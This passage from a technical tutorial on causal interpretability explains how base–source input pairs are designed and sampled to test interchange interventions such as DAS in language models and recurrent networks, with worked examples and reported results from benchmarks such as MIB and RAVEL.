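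The published scores suggest that Geiger and colleagues' data came close to that. In the third layer, alignments for the first pair's relation scored 0.50 at every subspace size they tried. If leaving the network unchanged had scored 0.82, DAS could have scored well above 0.50 by finding a subspace with little effect on the output.

The price task has both problems, because a failed check on one bound masks the other. Wu and colleagues measured accuracy with a random rotation in place of the learned one. It was about 0.50 for the two causal models with boundary checks and about 0.60 for the two that use the whole bracket or its midpoint. They attribute the higher figure to how often the intervention flips the original label. If the random swaps mostly left Alpaca's answer unchanged, the formula for a two-answer task puts *p* at about 50% for the first two models and 36% for the others. The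 best scores, 0.90 for L and 0.72 for the bracket, therefore have different baselines.

The other baseline, a dummy that always gives the most frequent label, scored 66%. Like label balance, this score measures how well a constant answer does, and it can be high or low at any value of *p*.

Geiger and colleagues' 2021 study of BERT came closest to removing the problem. They took 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, tried all one million ordered pairs at each site, and reported success rates only for interventions that should change the label. A site where swaps had no effect on the output would score zero on that measure. Their main result used a looser rule. For each site, they looked for the largest set of examples in which every pair passed in both directions, and they required only one pair in the set to be label-changing. A set of 100 examples contains 4,950 pairs, so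 4,949 of them could be label-preserving. A site where swaps have no effect can't qualify, because it fails on the one label-changing pair, but a site that passes on only one such pair could still have a large set.

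## Pairs that tell one variable from another

A success on a label-changing pair shows that the swap moved something, but it may not show which variable moved. In the carry test, for example, swaps that seemed to move the carry in Llama 3.1 were probably moving the tens digit of the answer. To tell the two apart, a tester needs pairs on which moving the carry and moving the tens digit give different outputs.

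A *discriminating pair* is a pair on which two rival hypotheses predict different outputs. If one hypothesis is that a site carries the variable *V*, and the other is that it carries *W*, the pair discriminates between them when

$$
C_{V\leftarrow s}(b)\neq C_{W\leftarrow s}(b).
$$

The hypothesis that the intervention moved nothing predicts the base's ordinary answer, *C*(*b*). A label-changing pair is therefore a discriminating pair with this hypothesis as the rival.

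A pair can separate a variable from one rival but not from another. The pair in the first addition example separates X + Y from the total (20 against 19) but not from Y + Z, which also gives 20. Only 6.7% of random pairs in that task fail to separate the two sums, because the sums give the same prediction only if the first number changes from base to source by the same amount as the third.

The share of discriminating pairs, *d*, determines how well a wrong hypothesis can score. Suppose that a site carries *W* perfectly and the tester scores it for *V*. The network gives *W*'s prediction every time, which is the right label whenever *V* predicts the same output, so

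$$
\mathrm{IIA}=1-d.
$$

A site that holds Y + Z would score 6.7% as a candidate for X + Y on random additions, but 100% on a dataset of pairs like the one above. The earlier result that a network scores 1 − *p* without an intervention is the special case in which *W* is "nothing moved".

### Position or letter

*MIB*'s multiple-choice task was built around two variables, the position of the correct option and the letter at that position. Each question states an object's colour and then asks for it, so the network needs no outside knowledge. The hypothesis is that the network first finds the position and then looks up the letter. A given site might hold either variable.

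In one example, the base prompt states that salmon meat is pink and lists the options A (gray), B (black), C (white) and D (pink), so the answer is D. Three kinds of source change the layout of the options but not the question.

| What the source changes | Source's options | Source's answer | Position moves | Letter moves | Nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | A gray, B black, C pink, D white | C | C | C | D |
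| Letters | E gray, Z black, F white, L pink | L | D | L | D |
| Both | E gray, Z black, F pink, L white | F | C | F | D |

When only the position changes, the correct option is third in the source. Moving the position makes the network answer with the base's third letter, C, and moving the letter also gives C. Both hypotheses predict the same changed label, so the pair can't distinguish them.

When only the letters change, the right option is fourth in both prompts. Moving the position leaves the answer at D, while moving the letter gives L, so this pair separates position from letter but no longer separates position from no effect. When both change, moving the position gives C, moving the letter gives F, and no effect leaves D, so a single output can identify which hypothesis is right.

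A swap with no effect scores one third for the position because it passes only the pairs that change the letters alone. Muratore and Mathis measured this score, 33.3%, on an unedited Gemma 2 model. A site that carries the letter also scores one third, because it passes only the pairs that change the position alone. These two wrong hypotheses have the same average, but scoring each kind of pair separately distinguishes them.

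The letter is harder to test than the position. In the table, moving the letter always gives the source's answer, so none of these pairs can distinguish swapping a site that carries the letter from copying everything. *MIB* notes that a full-vector swap at the last layer of the last token must succeed for the letter, because the network produces its next token from that vector. At their best layers, full-vector swaps score 99% or 100% for the letter in all three networks tested. For the position, they score 77% in Gemma 2 and 68% in Llama 3.1, but 99% in Qwen 2.5, the smallest of the three.

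The sources also don't test for a possible third variable, the colour itself. Pink is the right answer in every source, so moving the colour would leave the base's answer at D, just as a swap with no effect would. This doesn't harm the test of position, because a site that carries the colour would score only one third. Finding the colour would require different sources, such as one that states that salmon meat is white and lists E white, Z black, F gray and L pink. Moving the position would then change the answer to A, moving the letter would change it to E, and moving the colour would change it to C, while a swap with no effect would leave it at D.

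### How three learned subspaces score on each kind of pair

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* breaks down the position score for DAS and for two subspaces trained by Muratore and Mathis' method. One was trained on the network's probabilities for the four options, and the other only on its top answer. All three subspaces are at the last token position in layer 17 of Gemma 2, and the scores are averages over three training runs. The last two rows below are predictions from the worked example.

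| Subspace or hypothesis | Position changed | Letters changed | Both changed | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 100% | 89.5% | 85.6% | 91.7% |
| Trained on probabilities | 100% | 91.4% | 79.3% | 90.2% |
| Trained on top answer | 100% | 81.0% | 84.7% | 88.6% |
| Nothing moves | 0% | 100% | 0% | 33.3% |
| Letter moves | 100% | 0% | 0% | 33.3% |

A site that carried only the letter would also get the perfect score in the first column, so that score is weaker evidence than it looks. The 89.5% in the second column rules out such a site. But the answer should stay the same on these pairs, so leaving the network alone would score 100%, and about one DAS swap in ten disturbed the answer. Neither a site that carries only the letter nor a network left alone can account for the 85.6% in the third column.

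The average can also rank the subspaces differently from the most demanding pairs. The subspace trained on probabilities is 1.7 points ahead of the one trained on top answers overall, but 5.4 points behind when both position and letters change. Its overall lead comes from the pairs that need no swap. The 5.4-point gap is a difference of only two pairs, because just 37 pairs in which both change remained after filtering out wrong answers.

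A pair that changes both position and letters can still fail to distinguish the two variables. If the source's answer letter is also the base's letter at the source's answer position, moving either variable gives the same output. Of the 50 pairs of this kind before filtering, 44 avoid this coincidence, and they are the pairs used in the earlier comparison of DAS with a full-vector swap. DAS gave the letter predicted by moving position on more than three-quarters of them and the source's answer letter on very few, which is strong evidence that it moved position rather than letter.

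After a full-vector swap, about 41% of the outputs on these pairs fitted neither hypothesis. The same swap scored 75.3% on average over the three kinds of pair, so it must have averaged about 90% on the two easier kinds. A reader who saw only the overall average would conclude that the whole vector carries the position fairly well, even though the swap gave the predicted letter on fewer than half of the pairs that could distinguish the hypotheses.

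Using digits as labels in one prompt and letters in the other eliminates accidental matches. Muratore and Mathis tested the subspaces they had trained on letters this way, without retraining them. With digits in the source and letters in the base, the network gave the predicted answer on 92% to 96% of pairs. With digits in the base, it did so on only 45% to 49%, compared with 32% without a swap. Gemma 2 answers 95% of digit-labelled questions correctly, so it evidently identifies the right option in those prompts, but it doesn't rely on this subspace alone to choose the digit, which pairs with letters in both prompts would not have revealed.

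### More rivals, and finer outputs

The same approach extends to more hypotheses, as long as the tester can make all their predictions differ. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) does this for three explanations of how a language model finds an item that the prompt has linked to a name. Here is an invented pair of the same form:

- **Base:** "Ann has ale, Bob has jam, Tim has pie, Sue has tea. Sue has". The answer is tea.
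- **Source:** "Bob has ham, Ann has pie, Sue has ale, Tim has jam. Ann has". The answer is pie.

If the site carries a position, the swap moves "second" into the base, and the output is jam. If it carries the name Ann, the output is ale, because Ann has ale in the base. If it carries a direct pointer to the answer word, the output is pie. If the swap has no effect, the output is still tea. *Mixing Mechanisms* calls the first three explanations positional, lexical and reflexive. For every pair in its dataset, they predict three different outputs, none of which is the base's answer. In the invented pair, an output of pie is still ambiguous, because pie is also the source's answer and could result from copying everything.

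In a small Gemma 2 model, the lexical and reflexive signals each pointed sharply to one item, while the positional signal was more diffuse. A diffuse signal can raise the probability of several nearby items at once, so IIA may understate it by counting only exact matches.

Sometimes no pair can discriminate by the answer alone. Another of *MIB*'s tasks uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", which should end with Mary. The two variables are the position of the repeated name (John comes second in the opening clause) and which name it is. The causal model predicts how strongly the network prefers Mary to John, measured as the difference between their *logits*, the raw scores from which the network computes its probabilities:

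$$
\Delta = 0.048+2.005\,P+0.768\,T.
$$

Here *P* is 1 if the swap preserves the position signal and −1 if it reverses that signal, and *T* is defined the same way for the name signal. A positive result means the network answers Mary.

| What the swap reverses | Predicted difference | Predicted answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.82 | Mary |
| Name | 1.29 | Mary |
| Position | −1.19 | John |
| Both | −2.73 | John |

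Reversing the name never changes the answer, so a test of the name variable that looks only at the answer has no label-changing pairs. Muratore and Mathis confirm that an unedited network scores 100% on it. Reversing the position and reversing both signals also give the same answer as each other. The four predicted differences are distinct, however, so *MIB* scores this task by the squared gap between the predicted and observed differences. This measure is finer, but its predictions depend on coefficients that *MIB* fitted to the network's own responses to swaps, whereas the label in the multiple-choice task follows from a simple rule.

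### Answers that should stay the same

In the multiple-choice task, a single pair can rule out both "nothing moved" and "everything was copied", but some tasks have no such pair. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark for separating the attributes of an entity, such as a city's country, continent and language. Suppose the base prompt is about Paris, the source is about Tokyo, and the tester wants to move only the continent.

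| Base prompt | Only the continent moves | Everything about the city moves | Nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Paris is in the continent of" | Asia | Asia | Europe |
| "People in Paris speak" | French | Japanese | French |

Each prompt queries one attribute. If that attribute is the continent, moving only the continent gives the same answer as moving everything. If it is any other attribute, moving only the continent gives the same answer as moving nothing. No single pair can rule out both alternatives, so the tester needs both kinds of prompt. Pairs that use the second kind are called *isolation pairs*. They keep the base label and test whether the intervention left other information unchanged.

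Huang and colleagues score the two kinds separately. For an attribute *A*, the *cause* score is the share of prompts about *A* on which the network's answer becomes the source city's value. The *isolation* score is the share of prompts about other attributes on which the answer remains the base city's value, averaged over those attributes. The overall score is the mean of the two:

$$
\mathrm{Disentangle}(A)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{Cause}(A)+\mathrm{Iso}(A)\big].
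$$

They tested several methods on Llama 2, a 7-billion-parameter language model. The benchmark covers six attributes of cities, and the other three are latitude, longitude and time zone. The results below are for cities not used in training. Standard DAS trains only on pairs where the answer should change, while multi-task DAS also trains on pairs where it should stay the same.

| Attribute moved | DAS: cause | DAS: isolation | Multi-task DAS: cause | Multi-task DAS: isolation |
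|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 83.8% | 30.1% | 65.6% | 82.7% |
| Continent | 86.4% | 67.3% | 69.2% | 92.1% |
| Language | 74.0% | 36.3% | 51.7% | 86.4% |
| Average of all six | 73.0% | 51.3% | 57.1% | 89.8% |

In a test with only label-changing pairs, standard DAS would rank above multi-task DAS for all three attributes because its cause scores are higher. But on the isolation pairs, when standard DAS intervened on the country, fewer than a third of the answers about other attributes stayed correct. Multi-task DAS has the higher overall score for cities, 73.4% to 62.1%.

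The size of the subspace has a similar effect. Huang and colleagues found that swapping more dimensions generally raised the cause score and lowered the isolation score. This is expected, since a larger subspace has more room for both the attribute and everything else about the city. A tester who chose the size using only label-changing pairs would therefore tend to swap most of the vector.

A low isolation score can mean that the method chose a poor subspace or that the network doesn't store the attributes separately. Huang and colleagues found country and language hard to separate with all five supervised methods they compared, but they could separate language and continent. They treat such failures as possible evidence about how the network organises its knowledge, and don't assume that any subspace scores perfectly on both measures.

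The isolation label also depends on the causal model. *MIB*'s model looks up country, continent and language separately from the city, so moving Japan into a prompt about Paris should leave the continent as Europe. But a country determines its continent, so another causal model could compute the continent from the country, and the same swap would then change the label to Asia. The pair therefore distinguishes between the two models. Counting "Asia" as a failure of isolation assumes that the first model is right, when the network may be following the second.

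### Why half of the prompts ask about the swapped attribute

*MIB* combines both kinds of pair into one score, with half of the base prompts asking about the attribute being swapped. Suppose that a share *w* of the prompts ask about that attribute, and that the two cities in each pair have different values for it. A swap with no effect scores 1 − *w*, because it passes only the isolation pairs. A swap that transfers everything about the city scores *w*, because it passes only the other pairs. An even split makes sense because it keeps the higher of these two scores as low as possible, at one half.

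Cities with matching attributes raise both scores. Let *c* be the share of prompts about the swapped attribute on which base and source have the same value. A swap with no effect passes those pairs too, so it scores

$$
\tfrac12\,c+\tfrac12=50\%+\tfrac{c}{2}.
$$

The number of possible values sets a lower limit on *c* when cities are paired at random. Huang and colleagues list six continents, 158 countries and 159 languages. Even if cities were spread evenly over the six continents, one pair in six would match, so the lower limit is about 58%. For the 158 countries, it is only slightly above 50%.

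Real cities are not spread evenly, which raises the floor further. In Gemma 2, random subspaces, which should have little effect on the answer, score about 61% for the continent, 50% for the country and 55% for the language. This pattern suggests that *MIB*'s sampling did keep cities on the same continent. DAS scores 18 points higher for the continent than for the country in the same network, and if the sampling did work this way, much of that gap was there before any training.

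The full-vector results fit the same account. At the best layer in Gemma 2, copying the whole vector scores 62% for the continent, 57% for the country and 56% for the language. A swap that moves every attribute together would produce scores like these, but so could one that moves almost none. Only the separate scores for the two halves would distinguish these cases.

The choice of source prompts also rules out the explanation that the intervention simply copies the source's finished answer. Half of the sources ask about a different attribute from the base, and the rest are Wikipedia sentences that mention the city without asking anything. Suppose the base asks for the continent of Paris and the source asks for the language spoken in Tokyo. Moving Tokyo's continent gives Asia, but copying the source's answer gives Japanese. If both prompts asked for the continent, the result would be Asia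 in either case.

### The problem with two answers

If a test uses only pairs whose counterfactual label differs from the base's answer, a swap with no effect scores zero. But when there are only two possible answers, the label is always the one the base doesn't have, regardless of the source. A swap that damages the network and flips its answer every time would then score 100% without transferring the variable's value from the source.

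In the price-bracket task, a different source fixes this. In the earlier pair, moving L, the result of the lower-bound check, changes the base's answer from No to Yes, and so does a swap that only flips answers. If the base stays 1.50 in [2.50, 7.50] but the source becomes 2.00 in [3.00, 8.00], both amounts are below their lower bounds, so moving L should leave the answer at No. The swap that flips answers still gives Yes, so it fails.

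Using the same base with both kinds of source makes the label depend on the source. The table shows how several kinds of swap would score in a two-answer task, assuming the network answers every base correctly.

| Effect of the swap | Label-changing pairs | Label-preserving pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Moves the variable correctly | 100% | 100% |
| Changes nothing | 0% | 100% |
| Flips every answer | 100% | 0% |
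| Makes the network guess evenly | 50% | 50% |

In practice, damage is unlikely to flip every answer, but it can still inflate the score by making the network answer No. The intervention then passes every label-changing pair whose base answer was Yes, so it could score highly if the tester drew most bases from the Yes answers. Balancing the base answers limits this score to 50%, but a swap that flips answers in both directions can still score higher.

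Tao and colleagues' test of in-context learning is open to the same objection, because every label differed from the model's original answer. Any disturbance that turned "dog" into "cat" counted as a success. However, the successes were concentrated in a few middle layers, which makes general damage an unlikely explanation. Using a source from the same class as the base would check this directly, since the answer should then remain "dog".

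The problem is much smaller when there are many possible answers, but a scoring rule can reintroduce it. If the tester compares only the sums with and without a carry, as in Muratore and Mathis' restricted rule, the network has just two possible answers. On every carry-changing pair, the label is then the answer it didn't give before the intervention.

Testers therefore need both kinds of pair and should report their scores separately, because averaging them can hide opposite failures, as in Huang and colleagues' results for language. They also tested features from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses an activation vector as a long list of features, most of them zero. Swapping the features chosen for language changed the language answer correctly only 5.0% of the time and left other answers correct 91.8% of the time, for an average of 48.4%. DAS scored 74.0% and 36.3%,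 for an average of 55.2%. The averages are only seven points apart, but the autoencoder swap did almost nothing, while the DAS swap changed the language answer and many others. Llama 2 answered about 97% of the city prompts correctly, so making no swap would have averaged at least 48%, about the same as the autoencoder.

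## Ways of sampling base–source pairs

With random pairing, the task determines the proportions of label-changing, label-preserving and discriminating pairs. Other sampling schemes produce more informative pairs, but usually by testing the network on a narrower range of inputs.

### Random pairing

The tester takes a list of inputs, pairs each base with a random source and computes the label with the causal model. Wu describes this procedure for three-number sums, where the tester swaps the candidate neurons between examples many times and counts the matches. The tester doesn't have to know in advance which pairs are informative, and the score estimates how well the alignment does on average across pairs of inputs from the list.

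Shuffling the list of inputs is an easy way to assign sources, because every input then serves as a source exactly once. On average, though, a random shuffle of any length leaves one input in its original place, making it its own source. This hardly matters in a list of 1,000, but *Programmable Semantic Interventions* shuffles each training batch separately, and in a batch of 16 an ordinary shuffle would waste one of the 16 pairs on average. Muratore and Mathis avoid this with a *derangement*, a shuffle that moves every input.

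The main drawback of random pairing is that the task determines the mix of pairs. Random pairing changes the label on 49.5% of pairs in the carry test, but only 3.1% in the five-input conjunction. It also can't remove a regularity that all the inputs share. If every multiple-choice prompt labels its options A to D in order, the third option is always C, so no pairing of those prompts can separate the correct option's position from its letter.

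This may explain a large gap in Muratore and Mathis' results on ARC, a dataset of school science questions whose options usually carry the letters A to D. On 589 random pairs of held-out questions, swapping their learned subspaces made Gemma 2 give the source's answer 94.8% of the time, compared with 25.6% without a swap. The same subspaces scored 70.0% on *MIB*'s edited ARC questions, which vary the position and the letters separately. A site that carried only the letter could do very well on the random pairs but would score about one third on the edited ones. The two tests also keep different questions and define success differently, so pairing may not explain the whole gap.

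Random pairing can also make a dataset look larger than it is. A list of 1,000 inputs gives a million ordered pairs, but one input on which the network behaves oddly affects 1,999 of them. Because pairs share inputs, the tester should divide inputs, not pairs, into training and test sets. *Polarity Composition Hypothesis* (Doan, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models handle negation, split 1,000 events such as "John visited PlaceA" into 700 for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing, and kept all prompts about an event in the same set.

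### Rejecting and balancing pairs

A tester who wants a different mix can set a quota for each kind of pair, then draw pairs at random and keep only those whose kind is still below its quota. The tester stops when every quota is full.

Quotas fix the share of each kind of pair exactly, and drawing the pairs takes little compute because the network doesn't have to run. Collecting 100 label-changing pairs takes about 100/*p* draws, where *p* is the probability that a drawn pair is label-changing. That is 3,200 draws for the five-input conjunction and about 102,000 for ten inputs. The quotas must be based on whether the label changes, not on the label itself.

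Using only label-changing pairs reduces the variety of bases. In the five-input conjunction, only two of the 32 possible bases can produce such a pair when the tester swaps the first input, the one with all inputs true and the one with only the first false. A test made up of these pairs does not measure whether the swap disturbs the other 30.

Stricter conditions shrink the pool further. In the two-input conjunction, only four pairs change the label when the tester swaps the first input, and a swap that copies everything from the source would still pass three of them. Rejecting those three as well leaves one pair, with base (false, true) and source (true, false). Its label is true, so a swap that always makes the network output "true" would score 100%. Setting quotas for several kinds of pair is therefore better than keeping only the kind that looks most demanding.

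### Choosing the base by the network's answer

Rejection usually relies on the causal model's answer to the base, but Tao and colleagues selected bases by the network's actual answer. Their base prompts use "cat" and "dog" in place of "true" and "false". They paired sources answered "true" only with bases answered "dog", so a successful swap changes the answer from "dog" to "cat".

The two prompts also contain different test questions. The base's question leads the network to "dog", so the network can't output "cat" by ignoring the swapped vector and answering that question again. Tao and colleagues call the share of successful swaps the *flip rate*, and treat 70% as adequate evidence and 90% as very strong. These thresholds are conventions and don't change with the number of classes.

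Tao and colleagues also ran a baseline in which both prompts used "true" and "false", so the swap had to change a base answer of "true" to "false". This baseline measures how well a class carries over when the network doesn't have to translate it into new words. They infer from similar flip rates in the two tests that the network processes both kinds of prompt in the same way, and from different rates that what the layer does depends on the answer words. The baseline can't detect copying, because copying the source's answer word also gives the right label, whereas a copied "true" counts as a failure when the prompts use different answer words.

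If pairs are chosen to guarantee that doing nothing scores zero, the dataset depends on the network. Two networks that answer differently get different pairs, so a difference in their flip rates may be partly due to the selection.

Even with different questions, the swapped vector might carry the source's question instead of its answer, and the later layers might then compute the answer "cat". Tao and colleagues tested this by changing the task in the source prompt. The base task was always natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). The source task was another question about the same kind of text, such as what domain it came from, and the answers to both tasks were "true" or "false". If the vector carried only the question, the later layers would process it as an inference problem, and their output would match the source's answer about half the time.

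In every setting but one, the flip rate rose clearly above 50%, and began to do so at about the same layer as before. This suggests that the source run had already computed an answer by that layer. Tao and colleagues consider this evidence weaker than their main result because changing the task may change much else in the network. Two of the alternative tasks also rely on simple word patterns that networks may use for inference, so the answers to the two tasks may agree more than half the time.

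### Small edits to a template

The tester can write a source by changing a few words or digits in the base, instead of searching for a suitable one. The causal model shows which edits change the variable. *MIB* uses such edits for half of its carry test because they keep the rest of the input and parts of the output fixed, which makes a swap less likely to have unintended consequences.

*MIB* lists several edits of the sum 27 + 64 = 91, which carries from the units column. The table shows the predicted output for each edit if the swap moved the carry, all but the last digit of the answer, or the whole answer.

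| Edit | Source | Carry moves (label) | Leading digits move | Everything is copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both units digits | 21 + 60 = 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| One units digit | 24 + 64 = 88 | 81 | 81 | 88 |
| One tens digit | 47 + 64 = 111 | 91 | 111 | 111 |

The edit in the top row was designed to change the carry, and it also keeps the last digit of the answer the same. The source's answer therefore differs from the base's only through the carry and matches the label, which makes this edit the least informative of the three. Changing one units digit rules out copying the source's whole answer, but not copying only its leading digits. Changing a tens digit rules out both, but the label is then the same as the base's answer, so a swap with no effect also passes.

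A test made of small edits therefore has to combine several kinds of edit. A single pair that differs in more places can sometimes distinguish the same possibilities by itself. For example, with the earlier base 17 + 25 and source 30 + 47, the output is 32 if the intervention moves the carry, 72 if it moves the leading digits, 77 if it copies everything and 42 if it does nothing.

Doan and colleagues designed such a combination for negation. Their prompts give an assumption and a claim, and ask whether the claim must be true, must be false or can't be determined. In a base prompt with the assumption "John did not visit PlaceA" and the claim "John visited PlaceA", the claim must be false. If the tester wants to move only the claim's *polarity* (whether it is affirmative or negated), three sources about the same event are enough to exclude the main rival explanations.

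| Source assumption | Source claim | Claim's polarity moves (label) | Assumption's polarity moves | Agreement moves, or the answer is copied | Nothing moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negated | Negated | True | False | True | False |
| Affirmative | Negated | True | True | False | False |
| Affirmative | Affirmative | False | True | True | False |

Here "agreement" means whether the two polarities match. Each wrong hypothesis in the table gives the right label for exactly one source, so it would score zero on the other two and average one third. Doan and colleagues report the lowest score across such contrasts instead of the average. For the claim's polarity, the lowest score was 88.1% in the language model Qwen3-8B and 77.0% in the smaller Phi-4 Mini, and none of the wrong hypotheses could produce either figure.

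An edit can also make a prompt harder for the network. Gemma 2 answers all of *MIB*'s original multiple-choice test questions correctly, but only 70% when the option letters are random and 74% when the answer's position changes as well. After Muratore and Mathis dropped the pairs in which the model answered wrongly, 50 pairs that changed only the answer's position remained, compared with 35 that changed the letters.

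The larger risk is that a narrow template tests only a narrow claim. *MIB* warns that the source input largely defines the task. In the sentence about Mary, John and the apple, a source that replaces one name with a random third name tests whether the network prefers the right name to a random one, not how it produces the right name. Varying the template helps, and *MIB* words each addition problem in six ways. Doan and colleagues found that their learned subspaces transferred beyond the original template to other forms of negation, but only partly to examples from an ordinary inference dataset.

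### Activations the network never produces by itself

The unintended consequences that small edits are meant to limit can arise from the geometry of a swap. A partial swap combines components of two real activations, and the result may be unlike any activation that the network produces on an ordinary input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, prove this with a simple case. Suppose that the natural activations fill a disc of radius *r* around the origin. The source lies on its right edge at (*r*, 0), and the base at the top, at (0, *r*). Taking the first coordinate from the source and the second from the base gives

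$$
h_{\text{new}}=(r,r),\qquad \lVert h_{\text{new}}\rVert=\sqrt{2}\,r,
$$

which is 41% further from the centre than any natural activation. The same thing eventually happens, given enough pairs, for almost any shape other than a box whose sides line up with the swapped coordinates.

Grant and colleagues also found that three kinds of intervention, including Boundless DAS, each produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural activations were from each other.

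The swap formula shows why the choice of pair matters. Projecting a vector onto a subspace never lengthens it, so

$$
\lVert h_{\text{new}}-h_b\rVert=\lVert WW^{\top}(h_s-h_b)\rVert\le\lVert h_s-h_b\rVert.
$$

A swap can't move the base's activation further than the distance between the base and source activations. In principle, this supports choosing pairs that differ by a small edit, although even a one-word edit can change an activation a lot. Grant and colleagues compared kinds of intervention, not ways of choosing pairs, so their measurements don't show how much small edits help in practice.

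An unnatural activation is harmless if the later layers ignore the unusual part, because the output is the same as it would have been without that part. It is harmful when the swap gives the right label for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues built a toy network in which an intervention produces the expected class by activating a unit that is inactive on every natural input. This would count as a success under IIA, although the network never computes that class this way without the intervention.

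In another of their examples, an intervention appears to work in one context but gives an unexpected answer in another. A test whose bases all come from one template could miss this failure, so the bases need to vary even when each source stays close to its own base. Grant and colleagues suggest that a large enough set of test interventions will suffice for many practical projects.

### Starting from the target answer

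The tester can also choose the label first and then build a base and a source that each lack part of it. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, did this for recurrent networks that read up to nine random tokens and then repeat them. These networks read one token at a time and keep everything they remember in a single vector. They tested the hypothesis that each position in the sequence has its own subspace of that vector.

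They drew a random target sequence and selected each position with probability one half. They made the base by replacing the tokens at the selected positions with random ones, and the source by doing the same at the other positions. Swapping the subspaces for the selected positions should restore the target. Here is their four-token example, with positions 1 and 3 selected.

| Sequence | Tokens |
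|---|---|
| Target, and output if the right positions move | b d a c |
| Base, and output if nothing moves | X d Y c |
| Source, and output if everything is copied | b 4 a 1 |
| Output if positions 2 and 4 move instead | X 4 Y 1 |

Since Csordás and colleagues counted a swap as successful only if the whole sequence matched, a wrong subspace is very unlikely to pass by accident. The tester does have to watch for pairs in which the base already equals the target, because no position was selected or the random tokens happened to match. With 30 possible tokens and a sequence of four, this has probability

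$$
\left(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac1{30}\right)^4\approx 7\%.
$$

It is 52% for a single token but 0.3% for nine. Csordás and colleagues report scores of 0.00 for their smallest networks, so such pairs must have been rare in their test.

All of the networks repeated at least 95% of sequences correctly, but how often the swaps worked depended on the size of the memory vector. With 1,024 numbers in the vector, the swaps restored the target every time. With 512 they succeeded 91% of the time, with 256 only 18%, and with fewer almost never. The pairs can't be the reason for the low scores, since pairs built the same way gave perfect scores in the largest network.

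Csordás and colleagues then tried variables that each hold two neighbouring tokens, which required different base–source pairs. Every token inside the sequence belongs to two such variables, so changing a random half of the tokens would change about three quarters of the variables. The swap would then replace most of the memory vector, making the test too easy. They therefore changed one token at a time and made the source match the base on both sides of it. For example, if the target is b d a c and the base is b d Y c, the source has to end in d a c. Only the source's first token can differ from the target, so a swap that copied everything could be detected only at that token. In this test, the networks with 256 numbers scored 97%, but the two smallest still scored about 1%.

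In the single-token experiment, starting from the target gives the same distribution of pairs as random pairing. At every position, one sequence has the target's random token and the other has a fresh random token, so the base and the source are independent random sequences. The pairs are therefore no harder than randomly chosen ones, though constructing them this way makes the right answer easy to see.

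Constructing pairs deliberately makes the tests harder when random pairing rarely produces the desired label. In the five-input conjunction, the tester can start from five true values, make the first one false in the base, and make at least one of the others false in the source. Both outputs are false without the intervention, but moving the first input from the source to the base makes the output true. About one random pair in 68 has this form. As with rejection sampling, the tester still needs some pairs whose label is false.

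The tester can also run the network on the target itself and check how close the swapped activation is to the natural one. During training, Grant and colleagues similarly pull the swapped activation towards the average of natural activations that have the intended values. In a synthetic test, this cut their measure of divergence from 0.043 to 0.024, while IIA fell only slightly, from 98.1% to 97.7%.

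### What curated pairing is worth in training

Muratore and Mathis measured how much the work of designing pairs helps when the pairs are used only to train a subspace. They studied the answer-position variable from the multiple-choice task, at layer 17 of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. *MIB*'s curated list provided 108 bases and their matching sources. They kept the subspace size and training budget fixed, and varied the pairing and the training target, which was either the network's own answers or the causal model's labels.

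| Training pairs | Network's own answers | Causal model's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Curated pairs | 89.94% | 91.40% |
| Same bases and sources, shuffled | 89.87% | 90.06% |
| Sources drawn only from the 108 bases | 84.24% | – |
| Random pairs from 383 prompts | 90.84% | – |

In this experiment, the variety of the sources mattered much more than which base each was paired with. Shuffling the pairings lowered the score by 0.07 points when the labels were the network's own answers and by 1.34 points when they came from the causal model. One test pair accounts for about 0.8 points, so even the larger drop is fewer than two pairs. Shrinking the pool of sources lowered the score by 5.63 points, or about seven pairs. Random pairing over all 383 prompts that the network answered correctly came within 0.56 points of full supervision, a difference of less than one test pair.

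The 383 randomly paired prompts came from a pool of 440, four times the 110 questions in *MIB*'s training set. This suggests that the pool contained each question's original version and three edited ones. If so, the random pairs benefited from earlier work to vary the positions and letters.

The task is also unusually favourable to random pairing. If the right answer is equally common in all four positions, three quarters of random pairs change the label, compared with two thirds of the curated pairs. In the five-input conjunction, where random pairs rarely change the label, the same shuffle could remove nearly all of the useful training signal. The experiment covers one variable at one site in one network, so we can't tell from it how often training still works with random pairs.

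The good result for random training pairs also doesn't show that random pairs are good enough for testing. Muratore and Mathis scored every subspace in the table on *MIB*'s curated test pairs, about 122 after filtering, which vary the position and the letters separately. That result is credible only because the test pairs could have exposed a subspace that carried the letter instead of the position.

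## Correct answers or the network's own answers as labels

A causal model of a task always gives the right answer, but the network often makes mistakes. On an input the network gets wrong, a label based on the right answer describes the task rather than what the network does.

In the earlier multiple-choice pair, the base labels its options X, C, P and A, and the source labels its options K, B, Q and D. The source's correct option is the fourth, but the network might wrongly pick the third and answer Q. If a site carries the position that the network picked, the swap then moves "third" into the base, and the network answers P. The causal model moves "fourth", so the label is A. The tester records a failure even though the site carries the variable that the network was using.

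Only mistakes on the source matter here, because the swap overwrites the position the network picked on the base. A site that carried the network's choice perfectly would have a score equal to the network's accuracy on the sources. In the price task, mistakes on the base matter too, because the base supplies the upper-bound check.

### Keeping only the inputs the network gets right

The usual remedy, which *MIB* applies, is to keep a pair only if the network answers both inputs correctly. Li and colleagues likewise analyze only correctly answered inputs, to separate failures of the explanation from failures at the task. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) studies how Llama 3.1 reasons about months, weekdays and hours. For each task, it draws 4,096 random pairs from prompts that the network answers correctly, and uses 3,584 to train DAS and 512 to test it.

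After filtering, the network's answer to each input is also the correct one, so the tester doesn't have to choose between them. But the filter checks only the final answer. In the price task, a network that misjudged the lower bound could still correctly answer No because the amount was above the upper bound. The pair would pass the filter even though the causal model's value of L for that source didn't match the network's.

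The main drawback is that the score covers only inputs the network gets right, so it can't show whether mistakes come from the same computation with a wrong value or from a different computation. *MIB* leaves explaining the network's failures to possible extensions of the benchmark.

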